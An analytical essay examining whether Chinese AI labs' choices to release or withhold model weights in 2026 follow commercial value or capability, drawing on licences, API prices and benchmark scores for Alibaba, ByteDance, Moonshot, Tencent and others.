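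For Z.ai, this was at best half right, because the company had closed one separate model and kept its main line open. Lv counts GLM-5.2 among the open models that Chinese companies updated in the summer of 2026, and Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 in August, after the staged release and safety tests described in its framework with Concordia AI.

The Strategist reports that Z.ai released a large open model that summer, one day after the American lab Anthropic cut off international access to Claude Fable 5. The article does not name the model, but it is probably GLM-5.2. Customers abroad who had just lost a closed model would have been unusually receptive to one that nobody could take away. Z.ai may have timed the announcement deliberately, but it must have already decided to open the model, because a company can't prepare a large model in a day.

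Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai and a professor at Tsinghua University, had defended mixing open and closed models well before GLM-5-Turbo. In May 2025 he wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs". He argued that using both would protect national security and help the wider industry develop. The article suggests that Z.ai's leadership had no objection in principle to closed models a year before the company needed one. However, Tang was explaining how to apply Xi Jinping's political thought to AI, so the article should not be read as a business plan.

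### Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Xiaomi

Moonshot released Kimi K3, its largest model, openly in the summer of 2026. In May, Moonshot technicians had told a writer for The Strategist who was visiting China that the research team favoured open source because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. K3's release suggests that the researchers prevailed. Given this disagreement, Moonshot's record of open flagships is weaker evidence of a fixed policy than it looks, because the company might decide differently if its finances or managers changed.

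DeepSeek has the clearest record. Lv reports that DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro as an open model on 13 August 2026, the same day Alibaba published the Qwen3.8-Max weights. V4 Pro's score on DeepSWE, which tests models as coding agents, rose from 12.8 in an earlier preview to 62.7 in the official version.

DeepSeek published the improved version of its model as well as the preview, even though it also runs a paid API. The API charged less than a seventh of the price of Grok 4.6, a closed model that Elon Musk's company released on the same day. Three weeks later, with its September update of Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba roughly did the opposite, leaving the earlier version free and selling the improved one.

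In April, ChinaTalk predicted that even a spectacular DeepSeek V4 would not change the other labs' finances. That may have been right, but by the end of August several of those labs were releasing their flagship models openly anyway. ChinaTalk also expected some Chinese companies to keep seeking attention with open models slightly behind the country's best, but that summer's releases were more ambitious. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max were among the largest and strongest models any Chinese lab had released.

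MiniMax also publishes its main models, including the video generator H3. So does Xiaomi, a phone and car maker that develops the MiMo language models. Neither depends on charging for access to a language model as much as Moonshot does, since MiniMax has consumer apps and Xiaomi sells hardware.

### Video generators

The leading Chinese video generators are released openly less often than language models. In April 2026 ChinaTalk named two that could compete with the best in the world, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 from the short-video company Kuaishou. Both were closed, as were the newer versions of Alibaba's Wan.

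ByteDance kept the next Seedance closed too, and gave customers access in stages. IT之家's *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 4K 模型，面向影视级画面生成* sets out the dates for Seedance 2.5, all of them in 2026:

- 23 June: ByteDance presents the model at a conference
- 13 July: its leading business customers get the API
- 16 July: ordinary developers get the API
- 31 July: consumers can use the model on the web and in a mobile app
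- 7 August: ByteDance opens the API fully for commercial use
- 23 October: it launches a 4K version, the strongest of this generation, as a trial for some business customers

Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 to selected users first, citing dual-use risks. ByteDance began with its leading business customers, and film studios and post-production companies were among the first to try the 4K version. A staged release can therefore come from ordinary product planning, so it is weak evidence of concern about risk unless the developer explains it further. Unlike ByteDance, Z.ai went on to publish the weights.

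ByteDance has closed both Seedance and its Doubao language models, though its chief executive, Liang Rubo, rates them differently. Caixin Global (2026) reports, citing people familiar with a companywide meeting on 6 August, that Liang placed Seedance at the technological frontier but said the company's language models had fallen further behind the leading foreign ones. Leading the field therefore cannot be ByteDance's only reason for closing a model.

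Some Chinese video models are open. Tencent published HunyuanVideo in December 2024, well before the Hy language models. The Decoder's *Tencent introduces open source video generator HunyuanVideo and challenges Sora* reports that it has more than 13 billion parameters and that, in Tencent's own tests, it outperformed two American systems, Runway Gen-3 and Luma 1.6, and three Chinese ones. Tencent called it the largest publicly available model of its kind. MiniMax, a start-up, was still willing to publish a video generator, H3, in 2026. But one release is weak evidence of a trend, particularly since Alibaba had stopped releasing its Wan models openly.

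ByteDance and Alibaba have been at least as strict about releasing video models as about releasing language models. If concern about cybersecurity and biology, the two dangers that Tencent's system card for Hy4 covers, decided what stayed closed, one would expect labs to be more relaxed about video. Video generators can produce convincing fakes, but they do not write attack code or advise anyone on growing a pathogen.

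### Mostly closed, mixed and mostly open

The table groups developers by how they released their recent flagship language models, with other releases used to settle doubtful cases. Tencent would have been in the first group in April 2026. Z.ai could reasonably go in the last group, because its main line is open and GLM-5-Turbo is a single exception.

| Group | Developer | Where the line runs |
|---|---|---|
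| Mostly closed | ByteDance | Closed: Doubao-Seed-2.0 (February 2026), Seed 2.1 (June 2026), Seedance. Open: Seed-OSS-36B (August 2025), research models and tools |
| Mixed | Alibaba | Closed: every Max model but one, and newer Wan video models. Open: Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026, text only) and smaller Qwen models |
| Mixed | Baidu | Closed: ERNIE 5.0 (November 2025). Open: ERNIE 4.5 (June 2025) |
| Mixed | Z.ai | Closed: GLM-5-Turbo (spring 2026). Open: GLM-5.2 (summer 2026), GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
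| Mostly open | Tencent | Closed: earlier Hunyuan flagships. Open: Hy3, Hy4 and Hy4 flash (the last two in November 2026), HunyuanVideo (December 2024) |
| Mostly open | DeepSeek | Open: V4 Pro (official version August 2026) |
| Mostly open | Moonshot | Open: Kimi K3 (summer 2026) |
| Mostly open | MiniMax | Open: main language models and the H3 video generator (summer 2026) |
| Mostly open | Xiaomi | Open: main MiMo models |

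## Does the line follow commercial value?

By December 2026, three of the four large internet companies (Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, but not Tencent) were keeping their current flagship language models closed, while the four start-ups published their main models. Commercial value explains most of this split, because those three companies have more customers for a closed model, and more computers to serve them, than a start-up has.

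The same reasoning applies when one company releases some models and keeps others closed. Customers can run a small model themselves or choose among many free alternatives, so its developer can't charge much for it, but it may lead them to the developer's cloud. Hardly anyone can run a model with two trillion parameters, so nearly everyone who wants one will pay for hosting, and the developer wants that business. On this view, a lab publishes a large model only when it expects to lose little hosting income.

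### What Alibaba wants to earn

In March 2026, Alibaba posted a 67 per cent fall in quarterly profit and pledged the same day to pass $100 billion in revenue from AI and cloud computing over the next five years, AP reported. Benzinga's *China's Alibaba Eyes $100 Billion In Cloud, AI Revenue Over Five Years* describes the figure as annual revenue. That must be right, because the cloud business was already taking in $6.2 billion a quarter, which would total more than $100 billion over five years without any growth.

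Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, predicted that "model-as-a-service", or charging for access to hosted models, would become the cloud division's largest source of growth. Later that spring Alibaba said it expected annualised revenue from AI models and applications to pass 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in the June quarter and 30 billion yuan by the end of the year.

The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports revenue of 61 billion yuan from AI cloud and computing services in the September quarter. The year-end target for models and applications is about an eighth of what the cloud business takes in at that rate. Much of the rest comes from services such as rented computing, which customers also need if they want to run an open model. But Alibaba expects model services to become its largest cloud product, so it would be odd to let other hosts sell its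 best model without paying for it.

Alibaba also needs the money. Its capital spending rose 60 per cent in the September quarter, it spent more cash than it took in, and its shares had fallen about 40 per cent since January. When Alibaba published those results, three days after Qwen4-Max went on general sale, its chief financial officer told investors that "AI monetization continues to ramp up".

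These figures show a motive for closing models, but they can't explain why Alibaba opened one flagship and closed the next, because the revenue target was the same in August as in November. Alibaba published its largest model in August even though it was selling $10 billion of new shares at the time to pay for data centres.

Alibaba's decision to end the free tier of Qwen Code in the spring of 2026 is weaker evidence. Alibaba may have wanted to earn more from its models, but a free coding tool also uses a lot of computing power, and the company could have wanted that capacity for other customers. A company can also charge for a tool without withholding any weights.

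The Qwen team also changed. Digiday's *Alibaba targets $100B in AI and cloud revenue over 5 years* reports that in March Alibaba moved its AI operations into a new unit called Alibaba Token Hub, days after news that Junyang Lin, one of its star researchers, was stepping down. The unit's name fits a company that wants to sell more API access. But five months later the reorganised company opened a Max model for the first time, which one would not expect if the departures had removed the defenders of openness. The claim that people left because managers wanted fewer open models is inferred from the timing.

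### Who can afford to give a model away?

ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that Chinese labs were closing models because they could not afford to keep them open. It estimated that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son, an early backer of Alibaba, had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese labs. The Chinese state had spent heavily on chips but had barely begun to support the labs. ChinaTalk concluded that small open models might help a company find customers abroad but would not pay for the largest data centres.

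Lack of money does not seem to decide which labs close their models. If anything, the richer labs have closed first. Alibaba held $73 billion in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September and closed its flagship model. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, according to a July report by Fortune (2026), and released Kimi K3 openly two months later.

The argument works better if it includes computing power as well as money, because labs that can't meet demand lose few sales to other hosts. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that Moonshot ran short of API capacity after releasing Kimi K2.5, and that some business customers offered commitments worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority. DeepSeek had similar trouble in August, when, as Lv reports, the coding community OpenCode warned users that V4 Flash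 was short of capacity because of unprecedented traffic.

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million about a month after it released K2.5, so a lab can publish a model's weights and still sell access to it. Moonshot might have earned more from a closed K2.5, or less if fewer people had heard of it.

The listed start-ups have also kept their main models open despite pressure from shareholders. In spring 2026, Thorbecke pointed out in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* that Zhipu and MiniMax had gone public and now had investors to satisfy. Both continued to publish their models that summer. But MiniMax had already found another way to charge. According to a summary on the developer site BestHub, which should be treated with some caution, the licence for MiniMax's M2.7 model lets people experiment freely but requires written permission for commercial use.

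### How a licence protects hosting income

Moonshot and Alibaba attached similar conditions to the two largest open models of the summer. According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 only required very large commercial users to display the model's name, but its licence for Kimi K3 a year later added a clause on "Model as a Service" businesses, which sell access to the model itself. Alibaba's custom licence for Qwen3.8-Max has a comparable clause (eWeek, *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*).

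| | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Must display the model's name | products above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | the same |
| Hosting businesses that need a separate agreement | revenue above $50 million in any 12 months | revenue above $20 million in any 12 months |
| Other businesses | "AI work assistants" need a separate licence above the same $50 million | internal use, customer-facing chatbots and embedded features are outside the hosting clause |

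The hosting thresholds apply to a company's total revenue, and Moonshot's also counts the revenue of affiliates. Amazon would therefore need an agreement before selling any access to K3. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls Moonshot's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud that resells models is already above it. Most other companies can ignore the clause. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* explains that a bank could use K3 internally or in a customer chatbot without asking Moonshot.

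A permissive licence would let a large cloud company undercut the developer and pay it nothing. Moonshot's terms require the cloud company to negotiate first, and Moonshot can refuse or ask for a share of the sales. If the cloud company has to pay a share, it must recover that money from its customers, so it has less room to undercut Moonshot.

Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and sought up to 30 per cent of the revenue from K3 on their clouds. The companies had not reached an agreement. Outlook Business adds that Moonshot had reportedly signed revenue-sharing deals with smaller platforms, and that the Chinese IT company Chinasoft had confirmed one.

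Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3. If a host charged the same and paid Moonshot the full 30 per cent, Moonshot would receive $4.50 per million without paying for any of the computing. Alibaba charges customers $4.50 per million output tokens for the closed Qwen4-Max and has to pay for the computing out of that. A lab can therefore publish a model's weights and still earn good money when other companies host it, provided that large hosts comply with the licence.

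When K3's weights came out, Willison found seven companies already offering the model through OpenRouter, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price. Hosts that owed Moonshot a share would have had a reason not to charge less. But the hosts may also have just copied the official price on the first day, so later prices would be better evidence.

The name requirement protects the publicity that start-ups in particular hope to gain from an open release. Thorbecke recalls that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi K2.5, which outsiders had long suspected before Cursor confirmed it. Moonshot gains little publicity from a product whose users don't know which model it's built on.

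The market for hosting is still small but growing. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese-developed models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July, according to figures from the spending-management company Ramp cited in Fortune (2026).

Licence terms are better evidence of a commercial motive than closure is, because they restrain competitors but don't stop criminals. Alibaba put the conditions on Qwen3.8-Max, where it had more hosting income to protect, and released the far smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. The conditions also mention "AI work assistants", and Alibaba sells one called QwenWork. Whatever Alibaba thought about the dangers of Qwen3.8-Max, it wrote the licence to keep large companies from using the model to compete with its own products.

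### Why open Qwen3.8-Max at all?

Qwen3.8-Max is the hardest case to explain by commercial value. Alibaba had a strong new model, a large cloud business and an ambitious revenue target, and it had sold every earlier Max model as a closed service. But in July it promised to release the model's weights, a few days after Moonshot announced that K3 would be open.

The usual commercial explanation is that K3 reduced what Alibaba could earn by keeping Qwen3.8-Max closed. Lv notes that capable open models make it hard to keep API prices high. Alibaba would then have had less to lose by opening its own model, and would have avoided looking like the only big lab that kept its best model closed.

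K3 put less pressure on prices than this suggests. It cost $15 per million output tokens, while Alibaba charged $6 for Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot's licence also made it hard for large hosts to sell K3 cheaply. Alibaba could have kept its model closed and still undercut Moonshot. K3 probably threatened Alibaba's reputation among developers more than its prices. Protecting that reputation is still a commercial motive, but it is harder to measure.

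Alibaba also kept back enough to give customers a reason to pay. The published weights lacked vision, and according to Qwen's model card on Hugging Face, the model has to reason before every answer. Users of the hosted version can turn reasoning off, but rival hosts have to generate extra tokens for simple requests, which raises their running costs. The limit on long inputs is less strict than it first appeared, because the card lists a standard context of 262,144 tokens that users can extend to about a million. In the card, Qwen twice recommends Alibaba's API to readers who would rather not run the model themselves.

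These limits and the licence kept Alibaba's commercial risk fairly small. The gain may have been small too. One copy of the model card shows only 978 downloads in the previous month, while people have downloaded models from the family billions of times. Hugging Face's counter is rough, the copy may date from soon after the release, and a single download by a cloud company can serve thousands of people. Still, few developers can have used the weights directly.

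Alibaba's decision not to release Qwen4-Max's weights in November is harder to explain. K3 was still free to download, and Tencent was already selling Hy4 and about to publish its weights. Alibaba could have used the same custom licence as in August and removed vision again. If open rivals forced it to release weights in August, they should have had the same effect in November.

A defender of the commercial explanation could answer in several ways. Alibaba may have learned that the open Max brought in few customers, or that other hosts took more business than it had expected. It may have decided that one open flagship was enough to restore its standing with developers. Alibaba has not confirmed any of these explanations, and each is easy to think of once the decision is known.

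### What do the prices show?

The closed Qwen4-Max costs less than the open Qwen3.8-Max, which suggests that closing a model doesn't necessarily let a company charge more. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the open model's API price as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. TecAdmin gives $1.50 and $4.50 for the closed one.

Suppose a coding agent reads 10 million tokens and writes 2 million:

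- On Qwen3.8-Max the input costs $20 and the output $12, for a total of $32.
- On Qwen4-Max the input costs $15 and the output $9, for a total of $24.

Alibaba cut the prices of both reading and writing by a quarter, so the saving is 25 per cent whatever the mix. In practice the saving may be larger. Alibaba reports that Qwen4-Max uses 35 per cent fewer tokens on Work360, its internal test of office tasks, and Stan reports that the average cost per task on that test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. The lower prices and the token savings together would cut the cost by about half. Cheaper repeated input probably accounts for some of the remaining fall, since Alibaba also cut the price per million tokens of recently processed text from $0.25 to $0.075.

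Closure may still have been valuable to Alibaba despite the lower price. Qwen4-Max uses about 25 per cent fewer parameters for each token than Qwen3.8-Max, so it should be cheaper to run, and Alibaba may have passed the saving on. The price cut matches the reduction in parameters, but this may be a coincidence. In mainland China the input price fell less, by 17 per cent, from about $1.70 (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*) to $1.41 in Beijing.

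Across the market, price does not reliably separate open models from closed ones either. The table lists the developers' own prices for output. Most come from Fortune's July report, and the Qwen3-Max price comes from China Innovation Watch's *Two opposing AI strategies in China* (2025).

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | closed | $50 |
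| Kimi K3 | open | $15 |
| Qwen3-Max | closed | $6.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | open | $6 |
| Qwen4-Max | closed | $4.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 | open | $0.87 |

Qwen3.7-Max, the closed model just before Qwen3.8-Max, would be the natural one to add, but its price is unclear. Alibaba's Qwen Cloud page lists $3.75 per million output tokens, while Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, lists $7.50. The lower figure is exactly half the higher one, so it may be a temporary discount. Alibaba raised its price when it opened the Max line if the earlier price was $3.75, but lowered it if the earlier price was $7.50.

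Closing one model gives its developer little power over prices while customers can switch to another company's model, but it does keep all of the closed model's customers on the developer's servers. If users wanted a trillion output tokens from Qwen4-Max in a month, they would pay Alibaba $4.5 million at the listed price. If other hosts could offer the model and took 40 per cent of that business, Alibaba would receive $2.7 million at the same price, plus any licence fees from those hosts. The listed price is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much closure is worth. Measuring that would require knowing how much Qwen3.8-Max traffic moved to other hosts after August and what those hosts paid Alibaba.

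### Is openness worth more than it costs?

Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, responded to the pessimism of spring 2026 by arguing that for China, giving up openness "could be more costly" than keeping it. She accepted that prestige does not pay for training and that Alibaba had reason to escape a price war. But she argued that open weights let Chinese developers build on one another's work, and that free models weaken the advantage American companies hope to gain from their enormous spending. Chinese open models had also reached Silicon Valley, where a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that, among companies pitching to the firm that use open models, about 80 per cent were using Chinese ones.

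Later figures support her on the scale of adoption. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that Alibaba had published more than 460 Qwen models and that other people had made over 300,000 variants of them. Rai says the 3 billion downloads came within six months, while eWeek gives the same total without specifying a time period. Either way, Qwen was far ahead of Google, which had 418 million downloads in 2026, and Meta, which had 227 million. Alibaba can turn some of this popularity into income because it also offers Qwen to business customers through its cloud in South-East Asia and Africa.

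A company that releases an open model shares many of the benefits Thorbecke describes with the rest of the country. When another Chinese lab learns from Qwen's weights, China's AI industry may advance, but Alibaba has helped a competitor. Her argument is therefore stronger as advice to the Chinese government than as advice to Alibaba. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Zhang quotes in the state-run *Global Times*, makes a version of the argument that applies to individual companies. He argues that a closed model is a product, while an open one creates an ecosystem that can be worth more over time than API sales.

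Even that does not require a lab to publish its flagship. Alibaba owes its popularity largely to models that people can run and adapt on ordinary hardware, and it still releases them. By publishing a small Qwen4 model and selling the largest, it can keep most of the ecosystem and the income from its most demanding customers. Moonshot is best known for its very large models and has no comparable range of popular small ones, so it has more reason to open its flagship. Companies have used its Kimi models; Fortune reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives K2.6 some of its simpler work.

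Thorbecke expected Chinese labs to mix open and closed models, and so far she has been more accurate than ChinaTalk. She named DeepSeek's next release as the test, and DeepSeek published V4. Tencent then moved towards openness, which is hard to reconcile with a general retreat from it. But she and ChinaTalk mostly disagree about which strategy pays. Both assume that labs choose on commercial and strategic grounds, so proving either of them right would not refute the commercial explanation.

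### What would count against the commercial explanation?

An explanation that can account for both opening and closing models predicts little unless its supporters specify in advance which companies will do which. The simplest such prediction is that companies with a large cloud business or a popular app keep their flagship models closed and the rest release theirs openly. Seven of the eight developers fitted this in December 2026, up from six at the end of August, when Alibaba and Tencent both had open flagships. That is better than guessing, but eight companies are a small sample, and the large ones differ from the start-ups in many other ways.

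Tencent's release of Hy4 is hard to explain by commercial value. Tencent has its own cloud and apps, yet it published the model under a licence that lets any rival host it for free. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed even though it scored far below Claude Opus 5.5 on two of four benchmarks in Alibaba's own tests, so Tencent's admission that Hy4 was well behind the best closed models doesn't show that it had little to sell. Commercial value may still explain both choices if Tencent expects to earn more from its apps than from its API, but showing that would require evidence from its accounts.

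Evidence from Alibaba could also weaken the explanation. If its income from Qwen3.8-Max stayed about the same after it published the weights, closing Qwen4-Max protected little revenue, and Alibaba more likely had another reason. The explanation would also be weaker if Alibaba released its next Max model in full under Apache 2.0 while it had plenty of customers and enough machines to serve them.

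The clearest counterexample would be a lab that withheld a model from paying customers as well as from people who wanted the weights, because it would give up API revenue. A lab that sells access to a closed model gives up none, so it can't show that it put anything ahead of money. Z.ai came closest with GLM-5.3, when it gave vetted security partners access before it opened the API, but the delay was short, and a few weeks of lost sales is a small loss in exchange for good publicity.

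## Does the line follow capability?

The claim that Chinese labs close their most capable models can mean either that each lab keeps its own best models closed, or that no lab publishes the weights of models above some industry-wide level of capability. In the first case, a weak company could close a model that a stronger one would release openly. In the second, two equally capable models would get the same treatment whoever made them.

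It matters for safety whether labs withhold only their own best models or all models above a certain capability, because what someone can do with a set of weights depends on the model's abilities, not its rank in its maker's catalogue. Their choices would look much like a release threshold only if labs across the industry kept models above the same capability closed.

### Comparing the scores

Outsiders can check both claims with Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which averages the results of language model tests. The company runs the tests itself, so developers can't pick which results to show. Its *Kimi* lists nine tests for November 2026, covering programming, command-line work, office tasks, professional documents, general knowledge, physics and scientific research.

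Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, because the company replaces tests that have become too easy. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how version 4.0 replaced knowledge questions that the best models had mostly mastered with harder business tasks. *Alibaba Cloud*, Artificial Analysis' comparison of the models that Alibaba hosts, listed a score of 45 in October for Qwen3.8-Max-0902, Alibaba's September update. In November, on a newer version of the index, the same model scored 34 and Alibaba's new flagship, Qwen4-Max, scored 43. The new flagship was therefore nine points better than the old one, although it would look slightly worse if its score were compared with the 45 from October.

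### Do labs close their own best model?

At Alibaba the line between open and closed models mostly follows capability, though the pattern took a while to appear. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 Max Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the closed Qwen3-Max a score of 31 on version 4.0 of the index. A reasoning version of the open Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 29, apparently also on version 4.0. A clear lead came only four months after Qwen3-Max's release, in January 2026, with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which works through a problem before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) puts it at 40.

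For 2026, the October comparison puts most of the Qwen models on one scale:

| Model | Released (2026) | Weights | Index score in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | September | closed | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, version sold through the API | August | closed | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, downloadable version | August | open | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | autumn | open | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August | open | 34 |
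| Qwen3.7-Max | May | closed | 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | April | open | 21 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April | open | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February | open | 18 |

The within-lab rule held in May, when Qwen3.7-Max scored eight points higher than Qwen3.6-27B, the stronger of the two April open models in the table. Alibaba had stopped releasing its large models openly in April, but its new open models scored at least as well on this measure as the far larger one it had published in February.

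Alibaba's release of Qwen3.8-Max in August reversed the rule that a company closes its best model and opens the rest. Alibaba published the new model, which scored 11 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max, and kept Qwen3.7-Max closed. Even Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a laptop, beat the closed model by five points. Alibaba may have kept Qwen3.7-Max closed because preparing a release takes work and hardly anyone wanted its weights once a better model was free.

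The exception lasted about three weeks. With the September update, a closed Alibaba model again led all its open ones, by five points. The lead was larger in November, when Artificial Analysis' *Alibaba Cloud* listed Qwen4-Max at 43 and the best-scoring open Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, at 29. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max had no score on the new version, but it had tied with Flash-Next in October, so it is unlikely to be far above 29.

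ByteDance is harder to judge because most of the figures are its own. If Seed-OSS matched the commercial Seed 1.6, as ByteDance claimed, the company wasn't keeping its best model closed in August 2025. There is some reason to doubt that claim, because ByteDance already had a strong closed model before Seed-OSS. In a 2025 test of 36 models on reasoning in Chinese, Jiang, Lu and colleagues ranked the "thinking" version of the closed Doubao 1.5 Pro first overall (*LLM Reasoning*). But nobody seems to have put Seed-OSS and that summer's Doubao flagship through the same independent tests.

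By 2026 the rule fits ByteDance better, mainly because its open model had not advanced. 张's *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线* relays ByteDance's claims that Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, the flagship it launched in June, matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at command-line work and comes close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on long programming tasks. The open model, which has 36 billion parameters and dates from the previous summer, would struggle to match that. There is little independent confirmation of ByteDance's claims. Artificial Analysis' *Doubao Seed Code*, which covers a closed ByteDance programming model from November 2025, has no current score.

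Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 is a generation newer than its open ERNIE 4.5, so it is presumably better. Baidu has fit the pattern of keeping the more capable model closed only since ERNIE 5.0 appeared.

The other five developers openly release the best language model they offer, or one nearly as good. All seven of Moonshot's Kimi models that Artificial Analysis tracks are open, including the strongest. Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August, level with Kimi K3, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. A lab could have a stronger, unannounced model that it uses internally, and outside tests would not reveal it. Among models that the public can use in some form, three of the eight companies keep their best one closed.

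### Is there a common ceiling?

The clearest test of an industry-wide ceiling comes from November 2026. By then Moonshot had replaced K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis lists as open with a score of 46. The closed Qwen4-Max scored 43. Artificial Analysis revised its index slightly at about that time, but Qwen3.8-Max-0902's score stayed at 34, so the revision probably doesn't account for the gap.

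If Chinese labs shared a capability ceiling for open releases, it would have to be at 46 or higher, since K3.1 Pro is open. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen4-Max, is below that, so a shared ceiling can't be why Alibaba kept it closed.

The three-point lead is small, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument fails only if Qwen4-Max is clearly the more capable model, and Alibaba's own results don't show that. Stan reports that Alibaba claimed to beat K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, but that in the company's charts Qwen4-Max scores 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and K3.1 scores 67.2. If Artificial Analysis found a similar difference on Terminal-Bench, one of the nine tests in the index, and weighted the tests equally, that test would account for about two of the three points.

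The November result was not an isolated case. The table compares a closed Qwen flagship with open models at three dates. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Date (2026) | Closed model | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| January | Qwen3-Max-Thinking 40 | Kimi K2.5 47, DeepSeek V3.2 42, GLM-4.7 42, MiniMax-M2.1 40 |
| August | Qwen3.7-Max 46 | Kimi K3 57, Qwen3.8-Max 56, GLM-5.2 51 |
| November | Qwen4-Max 43 | Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 |

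The August scores come from The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. They make the argument look a little stronger than it is, because Qwen3.7-Max was then almost three months old. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* places it in the top rank of Chinese models at its launch in May. But Epoch AI dates Qwen3.7-Max to 19 May and the open GLM-5.2 to 16 June, so a stronger open model was available within a month.

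Alibaba could still have an undisclosed capability limit above which it keeps models closed. It openly released a model that scored 40 on the October scale and kept one that scored 45 closed, so a limit between those scores would fit everything it has done since August. But Alibaba had closed several weaker Max models before August for some reason unrelated to such a limit, and that reason could equally explain the later closures.

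### Does size draw a better line?

Parameter count is easier to look up than capability, and for a while it seemed to separate Alibaba's open models from its closed ones. It no longer does, because Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max openly and kept Qwen4-Max closed, though each has 2.4 trillion parameters in its main network.

Size also doesn't explain which models are open when comparing different companies' models. The open K3 is larger than the closed Qwen4-Max in both total and active parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for K3, 104 billion of them active. Qwen4-Max has about 2.7 trillion, even counting its lookup table, and 71 billion active. Moonshot had also published a trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2, before Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max.

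Size is a poor guide to capability. Willison (2026) points out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. DeepSeek's model is more than 60 times as large as Qwen's. In October, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 125 billion parameters, tied with Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion.

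Larger models regain part of their advantage on harder tests. Qwen3.8-27B scored about three quarters as high as Qwen3.8-Max-0902 in October, but less than three fifths as high on the November version. Small models may have caught up mostly on the kinds of task that the older tests measured. Even so, parameter count would be a bad way to decide which models are too capable to publish. A lab that used it would have held back the February Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, and released the far more capable 27-billion-parameter one six months later.

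ByteDance may build a larger model than any of these. In August, the Chinese technology site DoNews carried a report that the company was discussing one with more than 5 trillion parameters. If ByteDance trains it and keeps it closed, China's largest model will be closed. That would be only weak evidence that labs keep models closed because they are larger, since ByteDance has kept its smaller Doubao flagships closed too.

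### How far to trust the scores

Developers' own figures need the most caution. Alibaba had ranked Qwen3.8-Max behind only Claude Fable 5, but in August *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* put it fifth overall on the index, behind several closed models and K3. ByteDance went further with Doubao 2.1, claiming the best result of any model on a set of professional tasks. Its chief executive's gloomier assessment six weeks later makes Doubao seem much less capable, although foreign labs had kept releasing models in the meantime.

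Independent scores also have problems. One is that the same weights can get different scores depending on how much computation the model uses. In November Qwen3.8-27B scored 20 when it reasoned at length and 10 with reasoning turned off. In August Qwen3.8-Max overtook K3 on a test of office work, partly by taking more steps. The Decoder reports that it used 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for its predecessor. A lab that used a score to decide whether to publish weights would have to choose how much computing power to assume, but people who download a model can use as much as they like.

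Small differences in score may also mean little. Epoch AI's separate capabilities index gives GLM-5.2 a score of 152.7, with an uncertainty range of 149.0 to 159.7. A three-point gap on the other index could easily be noise, which is another reason to treat Qwen4-Max and K3.1 Pro as roughly equal.

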